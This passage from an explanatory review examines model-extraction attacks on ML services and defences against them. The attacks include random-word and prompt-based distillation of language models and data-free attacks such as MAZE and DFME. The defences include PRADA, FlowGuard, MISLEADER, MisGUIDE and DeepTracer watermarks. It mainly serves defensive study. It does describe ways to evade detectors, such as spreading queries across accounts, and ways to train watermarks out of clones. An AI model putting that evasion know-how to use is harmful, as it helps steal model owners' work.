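*Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna and colleagues, 2020) is an early study and the closest parallel to a noise attack on images. The attackers sent sequences of random words to models built on BERT, a language model from Google, and trained copies on the answers. The copies worked well for several tasks, even though most of the queries were nonsense. But the attackers made them by fine-tuning public models that had already learned a great deal about language from real text, so the copies didn't have to learn English from the random words. The words also came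 from a fixed random procedure rather than a generator that improved during the attack.

Later efforts to copy models have mostly used meaningful prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources, and later work that used better prompts to keep the cost down. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. This kind of distillation needs only the stronger model's outputs, so there is no need to train a generator against that model.

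A single accuracy figure is a fair summary of a clone that sorts pictures into ten classes, but a poor summary of a clone that writes text. In an early study cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies picked up ChatGPT's style but were much less reliable on facts. The study covered older models and one way of training them, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded company could achieve now.

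## How can a model's owner detect or weaken the attack?

An owner can check the queries, alter the answers, train the target to be hard to copy, or give it a hidden mark that also shows up in clones. Nearly every option has some downside for honest customers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off between usefulness and security as critical. Most tests of defences, like most tests of attacks, use CIFAR-10.

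### Checking one customer's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that measures the distances between each customer's queries. The distance between two unrelated images combines differences at thousands of pixels, so over many pairs the distances tend to form a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if the distances fail the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a normal distribution.

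The distances look different when an attacker makes new queries by altering old ones, as in Jacobian-based augmentation. With a step of 0.1, each new CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the image it came from, unless some pixels hit the edge of the valid range. These nearly identical distances form a spike in the distribution. Juuti and colleagues reported in 2018 that PRADA detected all previous attacks without a false alarm, but MAZE and DFME came later.

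*FDINet* (2023) uses the target's internal activations instead of the images. Its "feature distortion index" measures how far the activations for incoming queries differ from those for the training data.

According to Schwarzer and colleagues, both detectors must collect enough queries from an account before they can flag it. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by spreading queries across many accounts.

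### Scoring each query separately

Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard to avoid this weakness. It estimates how likely each query would be in traffic from honest users, regardless of who sent it, and blocks the unlikely ones.

The estimate comes from a *normalising flow*, a model that turns random noise into realistic data by moving each point along a smooth path. To train it, the owner draws some noise $x_0$, a real image $x_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1. A network $f$ then learns to predict the direction and speed of travel along the straight line between them:

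$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\rVert^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The flow also runs backwards. FlowGuard treats a query $x$ as the end of a path, traces it back to the noise $z_0$ where the path began, and calculates

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right) dt$$

The first term measures how typical the noise is. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches the space, because stretching spreads the same probability over a larger region.

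Suppose the data are single numbers and the flow doubles the noise it starts with. A query of 1 traces back to noise of 0.5, and a query of 6 to noise of 3. Under a standard normal distribution, the logarithms of the two noise densities are −1.04 and −5.42. Doubling subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from each, so the scores are −1.74 and −6.11. With a threshold of −4, FlowGuard would accept the first query and block the second.

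This works against a data-free attack if the generator's images help train the clone but rarely resemble legitimate queries. In a small example with a threshold of 5,000, five CIFAR-10 photographs scored between 8,479 and 16,886, while five MAZE images scored between −1,504 and −1,349.

### How well the detectors worked

Schwarzer and colleagues compared all three detectors on a CIFAR-10 target, using 200 attack queries and 200 benign ones for each test. They ran each attack from one account, then again with the same number of queries spread over 100 accounts.

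| Detector | Attack | Attacking queries flagged, one account (%) | Attacking queries flagged, 100 accounts (%) | Honest queries flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3 | 0 | 0 |
| FDINet | MAZE | 54.5 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| FDINet | DisGUIDE | 100 | 100 | 53.0 |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 17.0 |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100 | 100 | 17.0 |

PRADA's fall to zero was almost inevitable. When 100 accounts share 200 queries, each sends only two. That gives PRADA a single distance, which is too little to test whether a distribution is normal. If 100 accounts shared the 20 million queries in DFME's main experiment, each would send 200,000, which is ample for the test. The result therefore shows that PRADA depends on knowing which queries come from the same user, but an attack with millions of queries would be harder to hide than the result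 suggests.

PRADA's success with one account conflicts with *D-ADD* (2025), which considers PRADA unsuitable against Knockoff Nets, DFME and DFMS-HL. But the tests in *D-ADD* simulated Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs. The distances between these photographs look much more like those between honest queries.

FDINet flagged more than half of the honest queries, partly because of where the researchers set its threshold. It rated a DisGUIDE query more suspicious than an honest one in about 99% of comparisons, so a stricter threshold could have removed most of the false alarms. For MAZE the figure was about 49%, no better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

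FlowGuard did best against distributed attacks, but the test was small. It flagged 34 of the 200 benign photographs, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 23%. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test only once. They also note that density models sometimes score unfamiliar real images higher than familiar ones, so FlowGuard's results on generated images may not hold for attacks that use real photographs.

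### Why false alarms matter so much

Attacking queries made up half of this test, but they would usually be much rarer in practice. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Out of 100,000 queries, a detector that catches every attacking query but also flags 1% of honest ones would flag 100 attacking queries and 999 honest ones, or about ten honest queries for each attacking one. At its rates for MAZE, FlowGuard would flag 96 or 97 attacking queries and nearly 17,000 honest ones, or about 176 honest queries for each attacking one.

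Flags are more useful when the owner counts them by account. Out of 100 queries, FlowGuard would flag about 17 from a typical honest customer and about 96 from a MAZE attacker, so a limit of 50 flags would easily separate the two. But honest customers with unusual photographs could have most of their queries flagged. Counting by account also gives up FlowGuard's main advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on knowing who sent each query.

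The assumption that one query in 1,000 comes from the attacker holds for an attack of 20 million queries only if the service handles 20 billion. On a smaller service, the owner could easily spot the attack by its volume, without analyzing the images.

An owner can start with a rate limit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest basing it on the number of queries an attack needs. Their clone reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries, which would take one account 200 days at 10,000 queries a day. They expect attackers to get round such limits easily by using several accounts, but this is harder if the service verifies its customers' identities. Rate limits help less against attacks that use pre-trained generators. The 62,500 images that Ye and colleagues used would take less than a week at the same rate.

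### Looking for a search in progress

PRADA and FlowGuard check for unnatural images, so they work less well when a pre-trained generator makes realistic ones. *DiMEx* therefore proposes the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, a defence that also checks the order of the queries.

The defence makes two checks. For the first, the owner trains several small models on different parts of the training data and measures how many agree with the main model on each query. Most should agree on an ordinary photograph, but fewer may agree on an image the attacker chose because it was hard for the main model to classify. The defence flags queries with little agreement.

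The other check follows the queries through the main model's internal activations. If $h_t$ is the list of activations for query $t$, the step from the previous query is $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The defence averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps:

$$S = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \cos(v_j, v_{j+1})$$

An attacker searching in a steady direction would produce a positive average. *DiMEx* gives an expected value of about 0 for honest customers, whose queries are independent, but the value should be closer to −0.5. In a high-dimensional space, three unrelated images are about the same distance apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle. Going from the first to the second and then to the third means turning by about 120 degrees, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

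The wider gap should make a steady search easier to spot. But DiMEx may not search steadily, because the steps within each of its clouds of similar images should zigzag much as honest queries do. The average cosine for each kind of traffic would show whether DiMEx's steps are steadier, but the paper doesn't report it.

These are the results for the DiMEx attack on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy lost by honest users (points) | Time per query (ms) |
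|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | – | 12.4 |
| PRADA | 61.2 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| Agreement check only | 55.4 | 0.8 | 13.8 |
| Direction check only | 41.2 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| Both checks | 21.6 | 1.4 | 14.2 |

The fall to 21.6% is hard to interpret because *DiMEx* doesn't define "attack success". If it means how often the clone agrees with the target, 21.6% is about twice what random guessing among ten classes would give. If it means the share of queries that got through, the clone might still learn a good deal from them.

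Honest customers may also send queries that drift in one direction, such as successive frames of a video. Like PRADA, the direction check depends on identifying who sent each query, because it needs several consecutive queries from the same sender.

### Giving away less in each answer

A service can round its probabilities to hide the tiny changes from which MAZE and DFME estimate gradients. If a small change to the input raises a probability from 0.8671 to 0.8673, an attacker who sees 0.87 both times cannot estimate the gradient from those two outputs.

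Rounding does little to stop a clone from learning from the answers themselves. Rounded to two decimal places, the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An attacker recovers logits of 1.92, −0.06 and −1.85 from these, close to the true values of 2, 0 and −2. Rounding should therefore have little effect on two-clone attacks.

Returning only a class label removes more information, but attacks such as DisGUIDE still work without the probabilities. Honest customers also lose the probabilities, which a clinic, for example, might want to use to identify uncertain cases and send them to a doctor.

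The owner can also alter the probabilities the model returns. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this. One adds random noise, and the other two choose changes that push the clone's training in a wrong direction. The changes to each answer could total at most 1.0. For example, changing 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 is a total change of 0.64 and leaves the same class on top.

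Against DFME on CIFAR-10, these defences reduced the clone's accuracy from 87.36% to between 78.06% and 84.28%. Against DFMS-HL, which uses only labels, the clone's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the undefended 84.67%. *D-ADD* explains that a perturbation that preserves the top class doesn't affect an attacker who uses only that class. The target's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, but this doesn't measure the harm to customers who rely on the probabilities.

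### Misleading answers to suspicious queries

The service has to return some wrong labels to affect attackers who use only labels. In *MisGUIDE*, Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) tried to limit these wrong labels to queries that look synthetic.

Their detector is a vision transformer pre-trained on a large public image collection and fine-tuned on the target's training images. It converts each image into a list of features. For each class $c$, the owner calculates the average features $\mu_c$ and a matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes how the features vary together. A new query with features $s$ gets the score

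$$\min_c\; (s-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (s-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class, which measures differences relative to how much the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, a gap of 3 adds 9 to the score for a feature that normally varies by 1, but only 0.09 for one that normally varies by 10.

If the score is above a threshold, MisGUIDE sometimes returns a random answer. A setting $p$ controls how often, from never at 0 to always at 1, and the main results use 0.7. (The published algorithm draws its random number from a normal distribution, which would give random answers half the time even at 0. A uniform distribution would match the description.)

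Gurve and colleagues compared MisGUIDE with Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence that alters the answer to every suspicious query. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Model | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME clone | 88.4 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| DisGUIDE clone, soft labels | 94.2 | 13.4 | 24.3 |
| DisGUIDE clone, hard labels | 87.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
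| Target, for honest users | 95.5 | 77.2 | 91.8 |

MisGUIDE made the clones nearly useless, even with hard labels, but the service's error rate on honest users' images rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. If a random answer is right one time in ten, this 3.7-point increase implies that the detector flagged roughly 6% of those images. Adaptive Misinformation protected the target slightly better but lowered accuracy for honest users by 18 points.

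Wrong answers are worse for an honest customer than a refusal, because the customer doesn't know they are wrong. An owner could accept that risk for a photo-sorting service but hardly for medical scans.

The choice of detector also makes the test less realistic. The vision transformer was about 98% accurate on CIFAR-10, better than the target it was protecting, so an owner who had it would presumably sell it instead of the target. The detector might also be much less reliable if the owner's private data didn't resemble public images.

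### Training a target to be hard to copy

Defensive training changes the target model before anyone queries it, so the service doesn't have to decide which customers are honest. Wang, Shen and colleagues introduced one such method, MeCo, in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*. They developed it partly because earlier defences needed too much memory and computing or could only prove a theft afterwards. Wang et al. (2024) describe another method, AAUG, in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*. It perturbs the weights in a way that changes the model's behaviour a lot on simulated unfamiliar data but only a little on the training data.

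In MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues train a replacement for the target by staging a theft. The replacement $d$ competes with a simulated thief $C$:

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,L\big(T(x), d(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,L\big(C(\tilde{x}), d(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term keeps the replacement close to the original target $T$ on the training images $x$. The second rewards it for differing from the thief on altered images $\tilde{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In each round, the thief trains for several steps to match the replacement's answers, and then the replacement trains for one step to differ more from the thief.

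The owner doesn't know what a real attacker will send, so the altered images are training photographs that the owner has cropped, flipped, distorted, recoloured or turned grey. Cheng and colleagues train three replacements with different architectures and average their answers. In tests on single replacements, clones did best when they had the same architecture as the replacement, which suggests a mixture should be harder to copy.

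The table compares MISLEADER with MeCo and two other defences, ACT and DNF. ACT fine-tunes the target to change its answers to unfamiliar inputs. DNF lets some inputs leave the network before the last layer, which makes the answers less predictable. Each figure is the clones' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, DFME | CIFAR-10, DFMS-HL | CIFAR-100, DFME | CIFAR-100, DFMS-HL |
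|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36 | 84.67 | 58.72 | 72.57 |
| MeCo | 51.68 | 76.86 | 29.57 | 59.30 |
| ACT | 46.57 | 73.93 | 23.95 | 55.38 |
| DNF | 53.91 | 76.51 | 18.03 | 52.98 |
| MISLEADER | 40.70 | 71.04 | 15.28 | 55.82 |

All four defences worked much better against DFME than against the hard-label attack, DFMS-HL. The owner can distort the probabilities that DFME relies on, but has to keep the top class correct for honest users. In these tests DFMS-HL also had a generator pre-trained on unrelated images, so its queries probably looked more like photographs. With hard labels, MISLEADER beat ACT by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, barely more than the standard deviation of either result, and DNF did better on CIFAR-100.

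On MNIST, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of DFME's clone from 98.76% to 11.81%. This is close to the 11.35% that a model would get by always answering "1", so the attack may have collapsed onto a single digit. That would still be a success for the defence, but a small change to the attack might undo it.

Honest users lost no accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test. The defended service scored 95.46%, compared with 94.91% for the original target, probably because it averages three networks, but it has to run all three for every query. The test used unaltered photographs. It did not measure accuracy on cropped and grey ones, which honest customers also send and for which the training makes answers harder to copy.

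Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical argument as well. They compare the clone's average loss on real images with its average loss on the generator's images, and prove that the gap is at most

$$2\rho\kappa W$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change, $\kappa$ limits how fast the models' outputs can change, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images. The researchers suggest that MISLEADER makes the clone worse by pushing the generator's images further from real ones. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the gap, so a larger distance allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the experiments.

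### Marking the target so that clones carry the mark

A *watermark* is a hidden behaviour that the owner can look for in a suspected copy. In the simplest kind, the owner trains the target to give a fixed answer to strange images, such as abstract art. *DeepTracer* argues that clones often lose these watermarks because the attacker's queries never activate the part of the network that stores them.

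*DeepTracer* builds its marks from the target's ordinary task. For CIFAR-10, the owner shrinks pictures of an aeroplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, tiles them into one image, and trains the target to classify the result as a frog. The four source classes cover the range of the training data well, and "frog" is the label an unmarked model is least likely to assign. An extra loss makes the target's outputs for the tiled images resemble its outputs for real frogs. A clone that learns to recognise the ordinary classes is then likely to learn the mark too.

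The owner keeps up to 2,000 tiled images that the target and a practice clone both classify as frogs but an unmarked model does not. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it these images and treats it as stolen if it classifies more than 20% of them as frogs. In tests, independently trained CIFAR-10 models classified at most 7.64% as frogs, so none would have been wrongly treated as stolen. The mark changed the target's accuracy by less than one percentage point on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

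*DeepTracer* includes tests against DFME:

| Target's task | Labels | Clone's accuracy (%) | Marked images given the owner's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Soft | 70.03 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | Hard | 68.21 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 25.85 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 16.69 | 97.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 3.53 | 34.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 5.18 | 75.60 |

The mark passed the 20% threshold every time, but only the FashionMNIST clones were accurate enough to be useful to a thief. The CIFAR-10 results are also hard to interpret, because a clone that labelled every image "frog" would be only 10% accurate yet match the owner's chosen label on every marked image, and the hard-label clone was not far from that. The false-accusation tests used models that were at least 80% accurate, so they don't show how often a poor clone of an unmarked target would be wrongly flagged.

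Attacks with real images give better evidence that a working clone carries the mark. A CIFAR-10 clone made using Knockoff Nets with soft labels was 75.87% accurate and classified 98.75% of the marked images as frogs. Nobody has shown the same for an accurate CIFAR-10 clone made with a data-free attack.

The main objection to watermarks, raised in *DiMEx*, is that they don't prevent the theft. Nguyen and colleagues add that a watermark can't stop a thief from using the clone to prepare other attacks. They also say that the owner needs access to the clone's internals to check for a watermark, but *DeepTracer* needs only the labels the clone outputs. A watermark could therefore help against a thief who sells access to the clone, because the owner can buy access and test it, but not against one who keeps the clone private.

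### Attackers who know about the defence

Anyone can read about these defences, so an attacker may prepare for them. No published work tests FlowGuard, MISLEADER or the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble against such an attacker. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trained against FlowGuard's density model could narrow the gap between attackers' scores and honest users' scores. Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

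Gurve and colleagues tested MisGUIDE against four versions of Knockoff Nets, including one that tries to reconstruct the original probabilities from altered ones. The clones reached only 13.63% to 17.48% accuracy. But these attacks weren't designed to get past MisGUIDE's detector, and Knockoff Nets is not a data-free attack.

*DeepTracer* has the most direct tests. In one, the attacker knew that the marked images combined four classes but not which four, and tried to train the mark out of a CIFAR-10 clone. The clone still gave the owner's answer to over 40% of the marked images. When the attacker also knew the four classes, the rate fell to 27.10%, still above the 20% threshold but by a much smaller margin.
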